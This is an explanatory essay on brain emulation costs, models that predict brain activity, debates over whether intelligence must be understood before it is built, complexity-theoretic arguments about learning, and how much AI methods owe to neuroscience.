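*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of experimental data, rather than computers or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Wiring data are becoming cheaper. The worm's wiring map cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, or some $5 million for 300 neurons. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost more than $1 trillion. Doing it for $1 billion would require a price of about $14 per neuron. Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain for $100 billion would require a price of about $1.16 per neuron.

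Recent maps of small animals' brains have cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and have more branches, and proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading every neuron in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people. Schons estimates that proofreading alone would cost about $1,000 per neuron. But in 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of examples checked by people. It reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If it did so across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about $12.50 per neuron. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, has estimated that taking the pictures would cost $200–300 million, which adds $3 or $4 per neuron. The total would be about $1.1 billion, so the $1 billion map is no longer far-fetched. Schons expects the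 first one to cost a few hundred million dollars, partly because new methods make neurons easier to tell apart. One method swells the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. Another gives each neuron its own colour.

Recording living brains is much further behind. In the 1980s researchers could sample perhaps five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now film up to a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a person. If growth continues at the same pace, researchers will reach the mouse figure in about 25 years and the human one in more than 50. Physical limits may stop that growth earlier, because light does not travel far through brain tissue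 and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

Schons's dates are nevertheless fairly early. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. Both could cost ten times more, he says, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it is not an independent source because one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report.

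The human date depends on a method that doesn't exist yet. Since nobody will be able to record every neuron in a large brain, researchers would have to infer what the neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Schons calls this approach speculative. His budget also looks low beside his other figures, because he estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion on its own. He doubts that AI will speed the work up as much as many people expect, since much of it involves handling tissue, and chemical reactions take the time they take. (Whether an emulation would arrive in time to affect the course of AI is a separate question.)

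The forecasts for small animals are firmer, because they mostly assume that researchers will do more of what they can already do. Emulating a small animal would also test the standard picture of neurons and synapses. If a fly emulation built on good data still failed to behave like a fly, that picture would be missing something important.

### Training a network to predict a brain

Many neuroscientists have meanwhile turned to artificial networks that learn to predict what a brain will do, without copying its wiring. For example, a mouse might watch films while a microscope records thousands of its neurons. The network receives the same films and predicts how active each neuron will be. Training reduces the difference between the predictions and the recordings. The researchers then test the network on films they kept out of the training.

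*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* examines a network of this kind, which has two parts. One part, shared by all the neurons, turns the film into visual features. The other has separate weights for each neuron, which determine how that neuron responds to the features. Researchers can train the shared part on data from many mice and then fit only the second part to a new mouse.

In 2025 Andreas Tolias and colleagues built what they called a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that they trained it on activity recorded while mice watched action films, and that it could predict how neurons would respond to entirely new images. Such models also learn facts about anatomy that nobody gave them. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes how researchers recently used a model's description of a neuron's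 activity to identify, fairly well, which part of the visual system the neuron came from, and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell.

The same article suggests why a model trained on some animals works on others. Brain activity seems to consist largely of patterns shared by many neurons, and the patterns are similar in different animals that do the same task. When a monkey compares two stimuli, for example, all the neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part in two sets of patterns, one for what the stimulus was and one for when it came. A model that has learned such patterns from several monkeys has less to learn about the next one.

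Predictions of human brain activity are rougher, because researchers usually have only scans, which average over huge numbers of neurons. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts how a person's brain scan changes as they watch, listen or read. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports a correlation of about 0.4 between the model's predictions and a group's average scan, on the cleanest data. This means the predictions account for about 16% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. For people whose scans it wasn't trained on, the model predicts the group's average response better than most members' own scans do.

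Other researchers predict behaviour without modelling the brain. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model that they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of the experiment and what the person has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. For people whose data was not used in training, it gave the choice they made an average probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than those models in nearly every experiment, and it also worked on some kinds of task that were not in its training data.

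Psychologists' models are less accurate than Centaur, but people can read them. In a typical one, someone trying two slot machines might keep a running estimate of what each pays and correct it a little after every turn. That is a claim about how people learn, and it could turn out to be wrong. No one can pick out such a claim from Centaur's billions of weights.

### Is prediction an explanation?

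Teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars on larger models of brain activity, hoping they will keep improving with more data as language models did. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or started building such models this year. It also reports that Bing Wen Brunton and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

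Sceptics' favourite example comes from astronomy. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately by adding circles to circles, with the Earth near the centre. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that Newton's law of gravity hardly improved the predictions at first. But the law also covered falling apples and tides, and it was short enough for a person to remember and reason with.

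A recent experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues suggests that a neural network, like the old astronomers, can predict the planets' positions without knowing the law behind them. The researchers trained a network on tens of millions of orbits simulated with Newton's laws, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each set of data they looked at. It had apparently learned rules of thumb instead. A network that predicts the activity of a mouse's neurons might have done the same, and this would be harder to detect because nobody knows an equivalent of Newton's laws for the visual cortex.

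Researchers can test whether a model has captured something real about the brain by using it to control neurons as well as to predict their activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes one such test. Several leading models had predicted activity in the visual cortex about equally well. Researchers used each model to design images that should make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys. Some models' images produced the chosen levels more accurately than others'. Projects such as Brain-Score, which ranks models mainly by how well they predict recordings, may therefore miss such differences.

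Even a model that passed every test might be too complicated to learn from. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". The Transmitter makes the same point with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the empire it shows, which nobody has any use for.

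Pavlick is right that a second black box is not an explanation, but an AI model may be easier to study than a brain because researchers have full access to its workings. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes using AI systems much as biologists use flies and mice, as stand-ins that are easier to experiment on. She and others also adjust language models to make their internal activity more like recorded brain activity. Findings from the model are then hypotheses about the brain, which researchers still have to test in animals or people. Interpretability research has progressed slowly, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach, at least with the largest models.

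Some of the dispute is about the meaning of the word "explanation", and laboratories can work without settling it. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) recommends that his colleagues adopt quietism, a philosopher's term for declining to take sides in certain disputes. Quietism would do no harm in the monkey experiment, where researchers could tell good models from worse ones without first agreeing on what an explanation is. Similarly, a doctor who wants to stop seizures may need only a model that correctly predicts which neurons to stimulate.

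The difference is harder to set aside when the question is whether people can understand their own intelligence. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) concedes that many complex behaviours have been hard to explain in terms of mechanisms, and suggests that neuroscientists may need a new idea of what understanding is. Sripada is more hopeful because he thinks large language models are starting to show how machinery can produce abilities like ours. If he is right, engineers built something that uses language before scientists could explain how people do it, and the explanation may come partly from studying the machine. Hawkins recommended the opposite order, in which scientists understand the brain before engineers build intelligent machines.

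## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

Hawkins thinks researchers must understand how the brain produces intelligence before anyone can build it. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves used a similar idea to dispute Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive around 2045. Allen supported brain science and had founded the Allen Institute, which later catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain.

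### Allen and Greaves's argument

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets the argument out as a series of premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers.
2. There are three ways to get that software: from a detailed science of the brain, by copying a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
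3. The science will not be ready by 2045, because research on the brain would have to speed up enormously, and it probably won't.
4. Copying will not work by 2045, because even a good scan doesn't show how the brain's parts behave, and scientists know little about that.
5. Starting from scratch will not work by 2045, because AI research is far from the goal and is not speeding up enough either.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

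The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the three ways are the only ones. Few people would dispute the first premise. A chess program from 2011 would play better chess on a computer a million times faster, but it still could not hold a conversation.

The complexity brake supports premises 3 and 5. Allen and Greaves thought that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain what they find. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's neural structure is "getting harder as we learn more". They added that important discoveries arrive unpredictably, such as that of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use.

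To illustrate the brake with invented numbers, suppose that explaining the brain takes 20 discoveries, that the first takes a year, and that each takes 20% more work than the one before. At a constant pace of research, all 20 would take about 187 years. If better tools doubled the pace every ten years, they would take about 38. The brake might delay the science by centuries or hardly at all, depending on how fast the work gets harder and how fast research speeds up, and nobody has measured either rate. AI Impacts similarly objects that Allen and Greaves describe progress as slow and the distance as great without comparable measures of both, which makes it hard to predict how far researchers will get by a particular date.

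Premise 4 has held up best. In an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves's essay compared a brain scan to a diagram of a bird's anatomy. The diagram would not be enough to simulate flight, because it leaves out how the parts work together. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and have run into the same problem. Cannon expected scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, and pointed to functional MRI, but functional MRI still averages over huge numbers of neurons. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human brain emulation, the late 2040s, falls after the deadline.

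### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reproduces his more substantial points.

Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", under which information technology improves exponentially, is not a law of physics and will hold only until it fails. Kurzweil replied that nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. Similarly, he argued, individual research projects are unpredictable, but the price and performance of computers follow a smooth trend. When engineers reached the limits of vacuum tubes, the growing pressure to find a replacement led them to one. This is a reasonable defence of a trend in hardware, but it does little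 to rebut premise 1, that hardware isn't enough, and insights into the brain can't be tracked by price as computers can.

Kurzweil used the genome argument against the claim that the brain is too complicated. He added that the cortex's pattern-recognising mechanisms, of which there are around a billion, are highly repetitive, which would leave much less to understand. He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to find out how different types and groups of neurons process information, and then give engineers the useful methods.

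The post called Allen the more realistic of the two and warned that simulating neurons and then scaling up would waste billions in America and Europe. The European Union announced the Human Brain Project in early 2013.

Kurzweil and his critics argued mostly about how fast brain science would move. Kurzweil mentioned only in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, but that point has turned out to matter more than the rest of the exchange.

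### Programs that nobody wrote

Premise 5 has become the hardest to defend. Allen and Greaves assumed that people who build a mind from scratch must know what software to write. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they say that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity."

This was plausible in 2011. One of the essay's examples, which came up in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, was that AI could not infer that a tightrope walker has excellent balance. A programmer could have typed that fact in, but she would also have needed to type in millions of others, such as that surgeons have steady hands and that a tightrope walker with a broken ankle will probably cancel the show, along with rules for when each one matters.

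Deep learning removes the need to write such rules. A language model begins with random weights, and training adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in each text. Sentences about circuses, falls and ankles each change the weights a little. After trillions of predictions, the model can answer the tightrope question, although no engineer wrote a rule about tightropes. One participant in the 2011 discussion suspected that once AI could draw this inference, human-level AI would probably be close.

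Engineers have to understand some things about training a network, because a bad choice of layout, data or error measure ruins the result. This isn't knowledge of how thinking works, and they can get much of it by experimenting. Some network designs came from neuroscience, but an engineer can test a new one by training it and seeing whether the error falls.

Training could count as a fourth route, missing from premise 2, or as a way of starting from scratch that is more promising than premise 5 implies. The argument fails in either case, because the complexity brake slows understanding, and training can proceed without it. The brake may still slow the interpretability researchers who try to explain the finished networks.

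### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so intelligence does not have to be understood before it can be produced. Random mutations altered animals' brains, and the animals whose brains served them better left more offspring. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes this point about both natural selection and gradient descent. Gradient descent is the method of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights in whichever direction reduces its error.

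Evolution shows that intelligence can be produced without being understood, but it is much weaker evidence about what engineers can do by 2045, because its search was so large. The path from the first nervous systems to people took more than 500 million years, and at every moment a vast number of animals were alive, each of them a trial. A method can work without understanding and still be useless to engineers who can't search on that scale.

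Engineers have a better method than natural selection for part of the search. Suppose a network has a million weights and someone can see only its total error. She could nudge one weight, check whether the error fell, put the weight back and try the next, but she would need a million trials to learn which way each weight should move. Backpropagation computes all million directions together, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Natural selection is more like the first method, since an animal's early death doesn't show which of its mutations caused it. However, backpropagation only sets the weights. Evolution also produced the brain's layout, learning rules and drives, and engineers have to find equivalents of those in some other way.

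There is also a selection effect, because people can only live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion trillion, its inhabitants would see a success, just as we do. Our existence shows that the search can succeed, but not that it usually does. Octopuses weaken this worry a little. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line had a complicated brain. So fairly clever animals evolved at least twice, though we know of only one species that developed language and science.

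### What AI could do by late 2026

The 2045 deadline is 19 years away, but the premise about understanding can be tested now. Results in mathematics have come quickly. By June 2026, AI had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called this impressive on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), but noted that for each problem AI solved, it had made no progress on hundreds of others. He also saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Clay Millennium problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

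One of those questions was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof found with AI settled it that November. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a number derived from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year in computational complexity, at least "for now".

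Software has changed almost as much. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

People built these systems without understanding how mathematicians find proofs well enough to program the method by hand, and they can't fully explain how the systems find proofs either. So, at least for research mathematics, Allen and Greaves were wrong that people would need a science of cognition before they could build the software.

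Larson could reply, as he did about Go, that mathematics has fixed rules and that anyone can check a finished proof. Training works well when a computer can score the answers, but much of life can't be scored this way. DeepMind's 88% fits that reply, since it is harder to score a decision about what a program should do than to check whether the program runs.

AI also still makes mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

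A machine that proves theorems but misreads simple pictures does not match people across nearly all mental tasks. Allen and Greaves may still be right about 2045, and engineers may need to learn from the brain to achieve perception or reliability. But anyone who thinks so needs a reason specific to those abilities. It isn't enough that nobody understands them, because engineers built machines that prove theorems even though nobody understood mathematical discovery.

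### A proof that learning is too hard?

A more technical objection is that, although training does search for the program, the search would take too long. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists, but ask whether anyone could find one from examples of human behaviour in a realistic time.

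They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program must fit in the memory she has, but it only needs to do slightly better than guessing.

The formal version writes each situation *s* as a string of *n* ones and zeros. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ counts as human-like in that situation. Her program *A* succeeds if

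Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing, and ε(*n*) is the required improvement. This improvement may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If two out of eight behaviours are human-like, guessing works 25% of the time. With *n* = 100 and an improvement of 1/*n*², Ingenia's program would need to be right only 25.01% of the time. Her chance of finding such a program can be low, as long as it is not negligible.

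Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the first finishes in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years.

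The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

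Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on the puzzle by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She would run it several times, in case of bad luck, and test the best resulting program on new strings. If a perfect program exists, her method must find one that beats a coin toss. Her program will fail the test if no short program can beat a coin toss. Either way, she would have solved the puzzle quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out if the usual conjectures are true, so she cannot have had a fast method.

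van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems are "decoys", which must differ from people in an enormous number of situations however impressive they look. They apply the same reasoning to large parts of the mind, such as language and perception. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could make the pieces and join them quickly would have solved the whole problem quickly. Unlike Hawkins, they do not recommend studying the brain first and building afterwards. They think cognitive scientists should use computational ideas to explain minds and give up trying to make them.

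### Hard in the worst case

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the proof. The examples come from human behaviour in the part about Ingenia, but they can come from almost anything in the part about the puzzle. A method might therefore learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the puzzle's strings, which need not resemble anything people do. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that no fast method can learn.

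A problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard in the case at hand. Suppose a host has to choose dinner guests who satisfy a list of conditions such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". The general problem is NP-hard if conditions can mention three or more people, but a computer can quickly solve even a very long list if no condition mentions more than two. Knowing that some lists are hard therefore doesn't show that a particular list is.

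Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. If human behaviour were replaced throughout the proof with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

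Real data are learnable when they have structure and the learner is suited to that structure. The moves in human chess games, for example, obey the rules, so a learner can ignore most of the moves someone might write down. In photographs, an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears, and the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Researchers call a built-in tendency like this an inductive bias. By contrast, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can learn to predict the output from examples.

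A defender of the proof could reply that people can also carry out scrambling procedures with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people write down the intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, the learner can learn each one separately, which may be much easier. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks anyone who wants to repair the proof must first define human behaviour mathematically, and nobody has done so.

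Complexity theory has made people pessimistic about AI before. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), David Chapman showed at MIT in the 1980s that no feasible general method would let a machine plan for every contingency. He concluded that the approaches then available had little hope of reaching human level. But people don't plan for every contingency either. Similarly, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Deep Blue still beat Garry Kasparov, because it only had to play better than he did on an ordinary board.

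Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out superintelligence. Ingenia has to imitate people, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without choosing its moves as people do.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to argue against the claim that making minds is intractable. If physical processes cannot feasibly produce beings who talk as people do, he argues, then either P = NP or human beings are an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident.

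The dilemma is less troubling for van Rooij and colleagues than it looks, because evolution didn't have to match a given set of examples and so never faced Ingenia's problem. Children come closer to facing it. A girl who grows up in Lisbon hears a limited number of Portuguese sentences, and within a few years she talks much like the people around her. She can do this because evolution gave her an inductive bias, a brain that suits the task. So at least one important kind of human behaviour can be learned in a few years from the right starting point, though this doesn't show that engineers have found such a starting point or where they should look for one.

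## How much has AI taken from brain science?

AI researchers have looked to the brain for a good starting point since their field began. Hawkins's advice to study the brain first has a good record if most of the important methods in AI came from discoveries about brains, but if few did, engineers have mostly managed without it.

A resemblance between an AI method and the brain isn't enough to show that the method came from brain science. Naval engineers could detect submarines by their echoes by 1918, about two decades before zoologists showed that bats use echoes to find their way, so sonar wasn't copied from bats. For each AI method, it helps to ask whether the discovery about the brain came first and whether engineers needed it.

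### Neurons that learn

McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron reached computer designers almost at once. In 1945 John von Neumann described the design that most digital computers still follow. His 49-page report cites only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. The report also has a chapter on whether the machine would be enough like a brain, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador notes in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, his 2024 history of the exchange between neuroscience and AI.

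In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an artificial neural network that learned from examples. Its output was yes if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold. It changed its weights only after an error, raising or lowering those of the active inputs. According to Zador, the idea of learning by changing connections goes back to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a synapse gets stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps fire another.

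Brain science came first here, but it supplied theory. Researchers did not describe long-term potentiation, which supports Hebb's idea, in detail until 1973, and McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron was not much like a real one. Even so, nearly all of modern AI rests on those two ideas. Engineers might have reached them another way, because statisticians had been fitting weighted sums to data since the early 1800s, but the people who built the first learning networks were thinking about brains.

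Researchers then needed a way to train networks with more than one layer of weights, which brain science could not provide. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot learn certain simple rules, such as answering yes when exactly one of two lights is on. A network with more layers can, but only if there is a way to adjust the weights in the middle. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, does this with ordinary calculus. Neuroscientists still have not found anything in the brain that clearly works the same way. In the textbook version, the error travels backwards along connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, whereas real synapses carry signals mainly in one direction.

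### Cats and convolutional networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular spot. Others, which they called complex cells, fired when such an edge appeared anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells.

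Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan in 1980, with alternating layers of the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. These networks, called convolutional networks, slide small pattern detectors across the picture. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels has only 25 weights, however large the picture is. A network with 1,000 artificial neurons, each connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture, would have 10 million weights to learn.

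This is the clearest case of AI borrowing from a discovery about the brain. But Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist who argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly run from AI to neuroscience, points out that even these networks assumed something biologically implausible from the start. A detector uses the same 25 weights everywhere in a picture, so whatever it learns from a cat's ear in one corner applies immediately in every other corner. Neurons in different parts of the cortex each have their own synapses, and no known process keeps them identical. If the 1,000 artificial neurons in the example each looked at only a 5-by-5 patch, much as neurons in the visual cortex each respond to a small region, they would need 25,000 weights instead of 10 million. Sharing one set of weights among them, the biologically implausible step, cuts the number to 25.

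Engineers might also have found the method without Hubel and Wiesel's cat experiments, because they were already running small filters across images to pick out edges. The method later proved optional. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, could match the best convolutional networks with very little built-in knowledge of how pictures work, though it needed about 300 million training pictures to do so. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery gave engineers a good shortcut when they had far less data and slower computers.

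### Dopamine

Temporal-difference learning is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late. A program predicts how much reward it will eventually get, takes a step, predicts again, and treats the change as an error in the earlier prediction:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the prediction in the present situation, *V*(*s*′) is the prediction one step later, and *r* is any reward received in between. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 80% after the next roll. Nobody has won yet, so *r* is 0. With γ set to 1, the error δ is 0.2. If the program corrects a tenth of each error, it can raise its estimate for the earlier position to 62% before the game is over.

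Richard Sutton published the method in 1988. In the following years Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains. The neurons fired when a monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that δ behaves the same way. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted, zero when they go as predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

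Sutton's algorithm came nine years before the explanation of the dopamine neurons. He had drawn on experiments about how animals learn and on dynamic programming, a mathematical method of planning. AI therefore owes something to psychology here, but Sutton did not need to know what happens inside an animal's brain.

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind wrote programs that learned the whole range of rewards an action might bring, not just the average. In 2020, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar, with some predicting more reward than average and others less. They had looked for this pattern because of the earlier work on the programs.

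In an influential 2017 paper, Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and three colleagues argued that neuroscience helps AI by suggesting new methods and validating existing ones. If a known algorithm turns up in the brain, engineers have a reason to keep working on it even when its early results are poor. Such validation is useful, but temporal-difference learning hardly needed it, since a program using the method was already playing backgammon close to the level of the best human players in the early 1990s.

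### Replaying memories

In experience replay, a program that learns by trial and error stores its experiences and trains on old ones in random order as well as on the latest events. It uses each experience many times, and recent events don't overwrite what it learned earlier. Long-Ji Lin published the technique in 1992. The best-known evidence that brains do something similar came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept.

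Replay became famous two decades later, when DeepMind used it in a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Hassabis and colleagues credit theories of how the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, trains the rest of the cortex. They may be right about their own motives. If so, brain science helped persuade some engineers to try an old technique again, though the technique did not originate there.

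### Attention, transformers and scale

In 2014, neural networks for machine translation typically compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues let the network use the whole original sentence at each step of the translation. For each new word, the network gives every original word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the numbers representing those words. A network translating "the black cat" into French might give "cat" a weight of 0.9 when it writes "chat", and split the remaining 0.1 between "the" and "black".

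Language models use a mechanism called attention, which descends from Bahdanau's version. Despite the name, he has traced the idea to school translation exercises, in which his eyes went back and forth between two texts. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's exclusive rights adds that this kind of attention would be awkward to build from neurons. Most steps in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights, whereas attention multiplies one set of activities by another. Hassabis and colleagues have a better case for the influence of brain science with another kind of network, which looks at a picture in a series of glimpses, much as people do.

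The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, moved AI further from the brain. Until then, many engineers had expected recurrent networks to solve the problem of processing language. These networks read one word at a time and feed their own activity back into themselves, as circuits in the brain do. A transformer has no such loops. It takes in all the words together, tags each with its position, and uses attention to combine each word with information from the others. This suits graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. It also means that the error signal used in training doesn't have to pass back through a long series of time steps, where it tends to shrink away or grow out of control.

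The Transmitter calls transformers "un-brain-like". They have no internal clock, so a transformer asked to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada needs help from another program. They also have no working memory of their own, so they process the whole conversation again, including their own latest word, each time they add another. Zador conceded in an interview with The Transmitter (2024) that transformers are almost a counterexample to the story of AI drawing on neuroscience.

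Research on scaling drew just as little on brain science. In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained many language models of different sizes and measured their prediction error, which fell along a smooth curve, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into helpful assistants, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A separate network learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The formula that usually links scores to preferences comes from statistics:

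P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores *r*_A and *r*_B, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 2 points higher, A's chance is 88%. The training stage often uses ideas from temporal-difference learning, so modern chatbots are still based in small part on the psychology of animal learning.

### Keeping score

The table sorts twenty well-known advances by how much they owe to brain science. The dates are those of the best-known version of each.

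| Debt | Advances |
|---|---|
| Strong: ideas about the brain led directly to it | Learning networks of artificial neurons (1958); convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak: there is a link, but engineers or mathematicians could plausibly have got there anyway | Temporal-difference learning (1988); recurrent networks (1990); experience replay (1992); rectified linear units, artificial neurons that stay at zero unless their input is positive (2011); attention (2014) |
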